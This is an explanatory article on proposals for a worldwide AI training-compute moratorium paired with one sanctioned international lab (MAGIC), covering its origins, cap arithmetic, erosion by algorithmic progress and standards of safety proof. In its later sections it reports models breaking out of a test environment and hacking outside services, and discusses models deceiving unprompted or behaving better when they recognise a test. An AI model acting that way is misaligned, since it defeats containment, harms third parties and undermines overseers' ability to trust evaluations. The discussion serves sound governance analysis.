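# A worldwide moratorium on frontier AI training with one permitted international AGI lab

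## What the proposal combines and how it arose

Under this proposal, governments would ban anyone in the world from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, and would jointly run a single laboratory exempt from that limit. Several authors proposed versions of the idea between April and October 2023, when a handful of companies were openly racing to build AI as capable as people. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set out the fullest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). No government has adopted the proposal.

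Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers train such a model by using specialised chips to process enormous quantities of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, such as additions and multiplications, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). (FLOPS, with a final S, usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.) The proposed limits apply to the total, so a developer could not get under them by training more slowly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes total compute as a key determinant of what large models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 can do. Hausenloy and colleagues argued that compute is also easier to police than algorithms or data because it depends on physical equipment that regulators can detect. They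 suggested a moratorium threshold of 10^24 FLOP, above which only one laboratory, the sanctioned lab, could train models. The rule that frees this lab from the limit is the exemption.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, but authors draw the line in different places. The technology investor Ian Hogarth, in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), took it to mean a system that can generate new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that the term has no agreed definition. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds people in most or all intellectual tasks; OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The vagueness of "AGI" matters more for the laboratory, where somebody has to decide what to build, than for the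 ban, whose limit officials can set in FLOP.

### Why authors joined a ban to a laboratory

Either half of the proposal could be adopted without the other. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime with a cap and no laboratory, in which states prohibit training above a threshold, monitor chips, restrict research that would weaken the limit, and verify one another's compliance. The difficulty with such a cap is deciding when to end it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that began the public debate, proposed that powerful systems be built only when there is confidence that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. It did not specify who would decide when developers had met that test. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence sets a stricter test, requiring broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public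 support, but it also names no body to apply it.

The gap extends beyond one organisation's draft. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) writes that the mechanism for relaxing a limit on AI has had little attention. Finke also reviewed eight earlier regimes, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None lists conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate how a single dissatisfied state may leave. AI poses a further problem, because if some of the necessary safety research is possible only on models above the limit, a cap without exceptions forbids the work that could justify lifting it.

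The sanctioned lab is meant to give the moratorium a way forward. In *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), its staff would study how to control powerful systems, and could go ahead with building them once they and world leaders had compelling evidence that this could be done safely. The proposal sets no date and no fixed standard of evidence. Finke similarly argues that any global AI project would still have to work out when to restrict development and when to resume, though in much better conditions than companies face today. Creating the lab therefore leaves open when to resume and makes an institution responsible for deciding.

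A joint laboratory without a ban has the opposite problem, because its competitors can keep training. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote of a "safety tax", the capability that developers give up when they choose safer designs, and accepted that unsafe systems would win under competition. They also admitted that the safer designs they had in mind could not compete with opaque ones given more compute. A careful public laboratory would therefore fall behind any company still free to train, and its members would soon face pressure to hurry. Miotti and Wasil argued that the cap would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race.

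Hausenloy and colleagues had another, weaker reason for the pairing. They objected to proposals that test a model only after training, because a system might improve rapidly during training. Overseers would therefore need to watch constantly and be able to abort a run. They concluded that development must become a monopoly in one centralised facility, with a moratorium on everything else. But inspectors with the power to stop a run could work in five laboratories as well as in one. The need for supervision during training supports strict licensing at least as well as a monopoly, so the case for a single builder has to rest mainly on the race.

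### Between many builders and none

One way to see where the scheme lies is to ask how many organisations may lawfully build the most powerful AI. David Wood (2024), in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, a post on the blog dw2, distinguished four answers:

- many organisations, all urged to take care
- one organisation in the world
- none, until it is clear how to make superintelligence safe
- none, with a stop to all basic improvements in AI as well

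The argument for a single builder, as Wood described it, is that a total pause will not last, because better hardware and software will put dangerous training within reach of more groups, and it is better for a carefully chosen team to do that training before a reckless one does. Wood answered that even a careful team under no pressure could lose control of what it built, and that a pause might last longer than people assume, partly because narrow AI tools could improve monitoring. Wood preferred to start with no builder and leave open the option of allowing one later, if scientists learn to predict a new system's abilities before switching it on.

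MAGIC is closer to that preference than its monopoly suggests. It would start with models as capable as those that already existed and stop whenever it could not show that its systems were safe, so for some time it might build nothing more powerful than what companies had already released. "The aim is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship," Hausenloy and colleagues wrote. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (March 2023) demanded a worldwide stop with "no exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries", which would also rule out a sanctioned lab.

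Some single-builder plans are national. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a proposal for one government-led project, in an American desert compound, that would aim for a strategic monopoly over the rest of the world. MAGIC would put the monopoly under joint control, so that no state could use it against the others. Other proposals include both a halt and a shared project but put them in sequence, whereas MAGIC would have the moratorium and the laboratory operate at the same time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a global halt would provide time, and a cautious development project could follow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting its cap.

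### From the pause letter to the Bletchley summit

The open letter of 22 March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The limit was set relative to GPT-4 rather than in FLOP, and no laboratory was exempt. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures.

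Hogarth signed the letter and in April published an essay in the Financial Times proposing the laboratory that the letter lacked. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and held a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies racing to build AGI. He prefers the name "God-like AI" to AGI and describes it as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, and thus treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. He calls his proposal, the Island, "a thought experiment for regulating AI in two distinct regimes". Experts trying to build God-like AI would work only inside "an air-gapped enclosure with the best security humans can build", with no network connection to the outside. "All other attempts to build God-like AI would become illegal", and systems built on the Island could be commercialised elsewhere only when they were "provably safe".

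The two regimes come from biology. Hogarth describes gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous, as under strict international regulation, and authorities have at times halted it after laboratory accidents. New drugs go through clinical trials and regulatory review. Hogarth wanted God-like AI handled like the virus research and narrowly useful AI like the drugs.

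Hogarth described the Island in only a few sentences, without specifying a compute threshold, which governments would own the facility, or what would count as proof of safety. Hogarth cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of an intergovernmental organisation doing potentially dangerous research without a profit motive. CERN is a precedent only for the shared laboratory, since no treaty forbids anyone else to build a particle accelerator. Hogarth also backed "a practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation", so the Island's staff would presumably have come from the firms already in the race. Hogarth expected the race to continue until a catastrophe made governments take the danger seriously.

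On 22 May three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post on governing superintelligence. They suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers: major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. OpenAI offered these as alternatives, whereas MAGIC would later require both. The post also proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate for nuclear materials, with authority over any effort above a certain threshold of capability or compute. It did not propose a ban. Halting superintelligence, the three wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. They had a company to protect, but their objection also bears on MAGIC, which depends on such a halt everywhere outside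 its own lab.

In June the UK government announced, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that Hogarth would lead a body with an initial £100 million for safety research, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Hogarth agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build such models. The taskforce's work included developing shared international safety standards and infrastructure and preparing for the first global summit on AI safety that autumn. The announcement did not mention an Island.

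The name MAGIC reached a wide public in September through the TIME article *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, by Andrea Miotti, then head of governance and strategy at the AI company Conjecture. In the article, the letters stood for "Multilateral AGI Consortium", and Miotti presented it as a possible "CERN for AI", a label others have used for quite different plans. Independent pursuit of AGI would be illegal, a global limit on compute would back up that law, and MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after showing them to be safe. The limit on compute was the only one of these elements not already in the Island, and it gave the ban a measurable target in place of the ill-defined goal of AGI. Miotti hoped that the United States and Britain would launch the institution after the November summit.

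The paper by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis followed in October and gave MAGIC four characteristics. It would be exclusive, so nobody else could train models above the threshold, and member states would require cloud-computing providers to block larger runs. It would be safety-focused, with a mandate to build advanced models as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible, moving to more capable ones only in stages. It would be secure, with systems cut off from the internet, compartmentalised work, background checks, and secrecy agreements that courts could enforce with prison. And it would be collective, founded by a treaty open to all countries, with its benefits shared among members. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis acknowledged that security and openness conflict, and as a compromise they proposed letting many countries take part in the moratorium but few people in the most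 sensitive research.

The paper offers "one positive vision of the future". Its abstract states, "We do not address the political feasibility of implementing a moratorium", and the paper also does not work out the laws needed to enforce one. It does imagine a beginning, in which the United States and a few other countries with most of the world's advanced AI development impose national moratoria and then build a treaty on them. But the paper is best read, and can fairly be judged, as a description of an end state. It gives no evidence that the leading states would agree to that arrangement.

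*Taking control*, from the same month, was closer to a political programme. Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote it for Control AI, a campaign group that started in October 2023 in the run-up to the Bletchley Park summit. They asked for MAGIC, a global compute cap, and a rule that companies below the cap but above a lower danger threshold must first show that their systems are safe. Under their plan, one country would impose a national cap, a second summit would consider a treaty six months after the first, and most major AI powers would sign within twelve months. Miotti and Wasil also graded the Bletchley summit's possible results in advance. An "adequate" result required governments to acknowledge a risk of human extinction and agree in principle to limit scaling (training ever larger models). An "excellent" result required them to accept concrete limits and commit to ending the race to AGI.

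At the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and commits its signatories to a shared scientific understanding of the risks, risk-based national policies, and further summits. It contains no cap on training and no joint laboratory, and does not mention extinction, so it fell short of "adequate" on Miotti and Wasil's own scale. The government's account to the UK Parliament also listed among the results a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a new British AI Safety Institute to test models. Control AI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* does not list MAGIC among its achievements, but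 still counts the summit as a success because the communiqué did not endorse the companies' voluntary scaling policies and the prime minister spoke of extinction risk.

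## The training cap and the lab's exemption from it

To enforce the cap, member states would first order the cloud providers that rent out computing power to block training runs that exceed it. Hausenloy and colleagues assumed that this would need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of customers' runs to enforce their terms of service and manage their business. They expected member states to verify one another's enforcement.

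This first step has two gaps. A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to refuse it, and a customer could split one run among several providers, each of which would see a total below the cap. Controlling the chips themselves would narrow both gaps, and Hausenloy and colleagues thought the moratorium could not last without it. In 2023 most commercial buyers could purchase AI accelerators (specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100), and nobody tracked the chips after the sale. Members would therefore build a directory of chips. They would also block exports of accelerators, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The paper cites an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. Hausenloy and colleagues expected that number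 to grow as chips became cheaper and more powerful.

### The tiers and the exemption

Miotti and Wasil sorted all AI training into three tiers. Below the danger threshold, developers would carry on as before. Between the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, a developer would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Above the moratorium threshold, only MAGIC could train a model. They set the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP, as the MAGIC paper did, but gave no figure for the danger threshold. A companion treaty draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), set the danger threshold at 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the moratorium threshold.

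The MAGIC paper sets two thresholds of its own, a "Frontier Threshold" and a higher "Horizon Threshold". The Horizon Threshold works like the moratorium threshold. The Frontier Threshold is milder than its counterpart in *Taking control*. A developer above it would face monitoring, reporting duties and audits by its own government, but would not have to prove safety in advance.

That difference matters because nobody yet knows how to provide the proof. Miotti and Wasil suggested that a company might show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions, or that jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) would cost more than $100,000. But they conceded that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until someone does, a conscientious regulator would have to reject most applications, so in practice the ban would begin at the danger threshold.

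A licence is open to any developer that meets its standard, but the exemption belongs to one named institution. A company with better evidence of safety than MAGIC would still have no right to train above the cap. MAGIC would also set and revise the thresholds, so the only body exempt from the limit would decide how strict it is for everyone else. Hausenloy and colleagues mention one way to soften the monopoly, a "compute bank" through which outsiders could use additional computing power remotely while MAGIC monitored their use of it. The treaty draft contains no exemption. It provides for an agency that would study powerful systems and could eventually lift the threshold, but gives that agency no right to train above it in the meantime.

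### What the limits mean in chips

Miotti and Wasil described 10^24 FLOP as "around the size of ChatGPT" and observed that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. Their other reasons, such as GPT-4's exam results and forecasts of AGI within a few years, support a low limit but not this particular number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. So when the cap was first proposed, the leading model of 2023 had already used about 21 times as much compute as it allowed, and the cap would have reserved training at that scale for the lab.

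A short calculation converts the threshold into hardware. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that they achieve 40% of that speed, or 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second. The time to reach the cap with N chips is then:

time in seconds = 10^24 ÷ (N × 3.96 × 10^14)

Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 29 days with 1,000 chips and about five years with 16. Finishing within a year would require about 80. Inspectors could therefore ignore very small clusters and still catch most runs worth attempting, if they knew where the larger clusters were. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known AI data centre, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) rates it as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. By the same arithmetic, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 minutes.

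The danger threshold would be much harder to police, because a single H100 reaches 10^21 FLOP in 29 days. The treaty draft also defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a literal reading would exclude most training arithmetic, which developers now do with 16 bits or fewer.

### Why the line has to keep falling

A fixed cap on compute lets developers build more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and preparing better data, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the compute required falls by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP must fall to 10^24 ÷ r^t after t years to hold ability constant.

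For some time the usual estimate was that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists that figure, from Epoch AI, with two others that imply halving times of six and seven and a half months. With an eight-month halving time, the cap would have to fall eightfold in two years to keep the same level of performance out of reach.

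Newer estimates of the rate are higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct check for newer models that match an older one's measured ability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter post, reviews this and other work. Its author's best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold each year once all stages of training are counted, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP set in October 2023, assuming that each rate held throughout.

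| Yearly fall in compute needed | Reduction in the cap over two years | Cap after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach the new cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end, Epoch AI) | 4× | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 228 days |
| 2.8× (halving every eight months) | 8× | 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 81 days |
| 10× (best guess, Epoch AI) | 100× | 10^21 FLOP | 44 hours |
| 50× (high end, Epoch AI) | 2,500× | 8 × 10^18 FLOP | 21 minutes |

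The best guess is that the moratorium threshold would by now have fallen to the level the treaty draft set for the danger threshold, which one H100 could exceed in a month. There would then be no tier between the two thresholds unless the danger threshold had also fallen.

Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw the direction of this change, if not its speed. They wanted MAGIC to lower the threshold over time and admitted that a compute limit might become unviable as advanced models grew smaller and cheaper. The treaty draft provides for a review at least once a year. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, a developer training just under the threshold right before a review could get results that would have required ten times the compute a year earlier. Miotti and Wasil also gave MAGIC the job of balancing the risks of setting the threshold too low or too high, but they reversed the two.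 They warned that a threshold set too low would let AGI emerge outside MAGIC, which is the danger of setting it too high.

A training cap might slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it, because some techniques save little compute in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed recent innovations from small language models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. An earlier study had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues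 could account for less than a hundredfold, even after adding estimates from other research. They extrapolated that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. The larger was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

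If future innovations follow the same pattern, developers held below 10^24 FLOP will gain less from them than frontier companies would. But the runs in these experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI's newsletter cautions that the paper extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude. Under a cap of 10^24, developers could also still use everything that works up to that size.

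Data is the weaker point in this defence. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved it 3.7-fold. Combined, those gains come to about 1.9-fold a year over six years, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. So erosion looks slower at small scale than at the frontier, but most of it came from better text, which a small developer can use as soon as somebody publishes it.

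Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of a small model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. If the cap followed that convention, a model under the cap could gain ability from models trained with far more compute than the cap allows.

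Progress at the frontier appears to have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and most general stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. Across 13 models since GPT-3.5, the logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

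That does not mean the cap would now erode seven times as fast, because loss also falls when developers use more compute, and only the gains from using compute better would carry over to models below a cap. The forum user gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing power almost at once. This is plausible, and it would make the recent slope a poor guide to the next few years. Progress could still come in bursts, though, which would be awkward for a regulator that reviews its threshold only once a year.

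Models also gain ability after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved greatly. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results. A cap on total training compute would cover this stage if regulators counted it. It would not cover the computation that a finished model uses while answering, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies as a further source of ability.

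Pachocki proposed loss itself as a shared measure for safety standards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes the idea as a commitment by companies not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better pretraining methods would not weaken such a limit, because they would directly lower the loss. But the limit would not capture reinforcement learning, and Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that companies would simply do more of it. A treaty limit on loss would also be harder to verify than one on compute. Inspectors can estimate compute by counting chips and hours, but to measure loss they would need access to the model and an agreed test text that no developer had seen.

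### Rollback or freeze

*Taking control*, in a version dated September 2025, still recommends a training cap of 10^24 FLOP. In 2023 that cap would have covered a small number of models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap. The largest with a numerical estimate, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI.

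Several of the models above the line are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's internal numbers. Training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24, and DeepSeek-V2 is almost exactly at the line. A government adopting the cap today would have to decide what to do about all of these models.

One answer is rollback. The treaty draft suggests this, because it would ban possessing and using models above the threshold as well as developing them. Companies would have to withdraw nearly all their leading products, and Epoch AI estimates that close to a billion people use ChatGPT each week. A state could enforce this against models that run only on a company's own servers, but it could not recall the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded. Chip controls would do little to help, because running a model takes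 far less hardware than training one.

The other answer is a freeze. The MAGIC paper and *Taking control* restrict training but do not call for existing models to be withdrawn, so as worded they would let companies keep the models they had. A company could go on selling a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, while a newcomer could not lawfully train one with a fiftieth of that compute. The firms that had trained the largest models before the treaty would keep their lead over every rival except the lab.

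A freeze would also need a rule for updates to existing models. If the law added the compute from new training to the compute already used for a model, every update to an existing frontier model would be illegal, even one that fixed a safety fault. If the law counted each run separately, a developer could improve a 10^26 FLOP model with a hundred runs of just under 10^24 FLOP each, nearly doubling its total compute. Neither MAGIC document specifies which method would apply.

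Governments could avoid both problems by setting the cap near the present frontier, at 10^26 FLOP or higher. That would give up the original aim of stopping at about the level of 2023, and it would leave a great deal of powerful AI development outside the lab. Governments would also still have to lower the cap over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It concludes that regulators must either cope with that many models or raise their thresholds over time. Raising the threshold makes sense for rules that single out the largest models for scrutiny, but a cap meant to hold ability constant has to be lowered, which would restrict a growing number of developers.

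### What the exclusivity would still cover

Under a freeze at 10^24 FLOP, only the lab could carry out large new training runs, but it would no longer have a monopoly on powerful models. MAGIC was meant to begin its experiments at about GPT-4's level, but anyone can now study an open-weight model trained with more compute than GPT-4 without an exemption. The exemption would matter once the lab wanted to train a large model with a new and safer design, or one more capable than those already in use.

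Even that advantage would shrink if the cap stayed where it was. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 achieves what 10^27 would have achieved in late 2023, nearly 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If it improves threefold a year, the equivalent is 2.7 × 10^25, slightly more than GPT-4 took. At either rate, outsiders could now train a model at GPT-4's level without exceeding the 2023 limit.

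The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the lab's lead. If the lab trains with K times the capped amount, and outsiders learn of new techniques as quickly as the lab does, they catch up after log K ÷ log r years. A lab with 100 times the permitted compute would be about four years ahead at a threefold yearly gain and two years ahead at a tenfold one. Secrecy could lengthen the lead, and distillation could shorten it. To preserve its lead, MAGIC would have to keep lowering everyone else's limit or keep enlarging its own runs, but enlarging its runs conflicts with its duty to stop whenever it cannot show that its systems are safe.

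## How work inside the lab would proceed

MAGIC would begin its research at the level commercial models had already reached. Hausenloy and colleagues gave GPT-4 as the example. Staff would experiment with a model of that size, looking for a design that did the same things but was easier to understand and had known limits, rather than training a bigger model. Once they could show that the redesigned model was safe, they would slowly extend its abilities. Whenever they could not show safety, they would stop building and wait for "new evidence and breakthroughs".

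In 2023, Miotti and Wasil wrote that frontier systems were not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks. Today's models are harder to contain. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. A lab that started from current models would therefore need its full security before the first experiment. It could instead start from models at GPT-4's level, but its safer designs would then be years behind products already on sale.

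Hausenloy and colleagues did not specify how large each later step should be. If each one doubled training compute, a lab starting from GPT-4's level would take six steps to pass 10^27 FLOP. At each step, staff would have to use evidence about a smaller model to judge one that did not yet exist. That is risky with present designs because, as the MAGIC paper warns, they often show unexpected abilities, some only after release to millions of users. A sealed lab would not have millions of users, so it would lose one of the ways developers now find out what a model can do.

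The stopping rule also weakens one reason for having the lab, which was to allow safety research that is possible only on models above the cap. MAGIC could not move to more capable models until it had shown that its existing ones were safe. If a missing safety method could be found only by studying a more capable model, the lab could not find it either. Breakthroughs would have to come from theory, smaller models or outside researchers. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted the outside researchers to work on basic problems such as interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and formal proofs of a model's limits.

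### Narrow tools before general systems

MAGIC's first products would probably be scientific results. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed beginning with narrow systems, each built for a specific scientific task, and hoped to build on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They mentioned a cure for cancer and longer life as possible goals. The lab would move on to powerful general-purpose systems once the narrow ones had automated research in their fields and the staff considered the lab's systems safe enough. This order does not fit easily with a programme that starts from GPT-4, a general model. Presumably the staff would study general models inside the lab but at first release only the results from narrow ones.

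Narrow systems are easier to check than general ones. Biologists can compare a predicted protein shape with the real one, but no single experiment tests everything a general assistant might do. Scientific results also cost almost nothing to copy, so member states could benefit long before the lab had a general system to offer, which would give countries a reason to join.

However, the lab would not need its exemption for this work. The moratorium would not restrict systems like AlphaFold, which a company built with far less compute than the cap allows. In its early years, MAGIC might therefore produce little that an ordinary research institute could not. Narrow tools can also be dangerous, since a model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons, so Hausenloy and colleagues would require the lab to verify that its results pose no safety risk before releasing them.

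General models have also taken over some of the work that the paper reserved for narrow ones. OpenAI organised 10,000 AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If a freeze left such systems in use, member states might see little reason to wait for a specialised tool from the lab.

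### What would count as proof of safety

Miotti and Wasil put the burden of proof on the developer, who could not proceed without affirmative evidence of safety. They contrasted this with "responsible scaling policies", voluntary rules under which a company keeps training larger models until tests reveal a dangerous ability. Passing such tests is reassuring only if somebody has a complete list of dangerous abilities and a reliable test for each, which nobody has. Miotti and Wasil wrote the detailed requirements for companies below the cap, but MAGIC would also need compelling affirmative evidence of safety before it built powerful systems.

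In their examples of evidence, a developer could show that it knew every fact its model had learned, could keep the model from using particular facts, and could prevent the model from ever producing certain content. These examples went beyond understanding how a model reaches conclusions and making it hard to jailbreak. At a minimum, governments should require compelling evidence that a system would not deceive people of its own accord.

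These examples vary greatly in difficulty. A regulator could estimate the price of a jailbreak by paying people to attempt one, but that would show only how well the model resists its users, not what it might do unprompted. Testing cannot establish that a model will never deceive anyone. If testers run n independent trials and see no deception, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. They would need 3,000 clean trials to support a limit of one in a thousand, and three million for one in a million. They would also have to assume that the trials resembled real use and that the model did not behave better when it recognised a test.

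Miotti and Wasil took the idea of a numerical risk limit from nuclear safety. They described the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit first as a 0.1% increase in cancer rates and then as a chance below 0.1% that a reactor increases cancer risk for people living nearby. The first limits the size of the harm and the second limits its probability. Under the commission's 1986 safety goal, which limits size, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by combining the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable record of failures, and nobody can collect statistics on human extinction. A legislature could enact a limit long before anyone could calculate whether a model met it.

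Miotti and Wasil admitted in 2023 that experts did not know how to show affirmative safety, and this is still largely true. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument like those other hazardous industries use. But OpenAI described this as an "aspirational north star", because new complexity emerges at each level of ability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November the company added that it could not yet rely solely on alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research, 日本時事新聞 reported.

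OpenAI also assesses how easily people can monitor a model. A model that writes down its intention to cheat, for instance, is easier to supervise than one that does not. Such evidence supports the claim that staff would catch misbehaviour in time, which is weaker than the claim that the model is safe. MAGIC's progress would depend heavily on which claim its overseers required. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted "provably safe" models, whereas Miotti and Wasil would accept extinction risk below an agreed level. Under the stricter standard, the lab might never get past its first stage unless alignment methods improved greatly.

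### The safer designs and what became of them

Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that a different kind of system would be easier to prove safe. They named two candidates, Cognitive Emulations and the Open Agency model, and acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence for either. They also argued from first principles that safe human-level intelligence must be possible, because humans exist and have not caused human extinction. The comparison is weak because no single person is much more powerful than everyone else, and people cannot copy themselves.

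Cognitive Emulation came from Conjecture, the company where Miotti worked. Conjecture planned to break human-like thinking into basic steps, build a component for each step from language models and ordinary software, and combine the components to do harder tasks. Each component was meant to perform its step with "perfect accuracy", and people would be able to follow how the system reached a result. In early 2024 the company was "all in" on this approach. Conjecture's web page *Cognitive Emulation* now presents it as a way to automate real workflows, using language models sparingly and for predictable tasks. Connor Leahy, who founded the company, led it until 2026 and is now US director of Control AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

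Researcher Eric Drexler's Open Agency model gives planning, decision-making, execution, reporting and auditing to separate systems, much as a company divides up the work of building a factory. Each system can be highly capable, but no single opaque system controls the whole process. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, developed a more ambitious plan along these lines in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In March 2024, he added a note that Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research agency ARIA, had largely superseded that draft.

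Safeguarded AI, which has a budget of £59 million, is the closest thing so far to a practical attempt at provable safety. An AI system produces software, or a controller for a machine, together with a mathematical certificate that it meets a specification, which might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. A small, trusted program then checks the certificate. Finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking one is comparatively easy, so people do not have to trust the AI that found it. They still have to trust the specification and the mathematical model of the world behind it. If the model leaves out something important, a valid proof can still certify a dangerous system.

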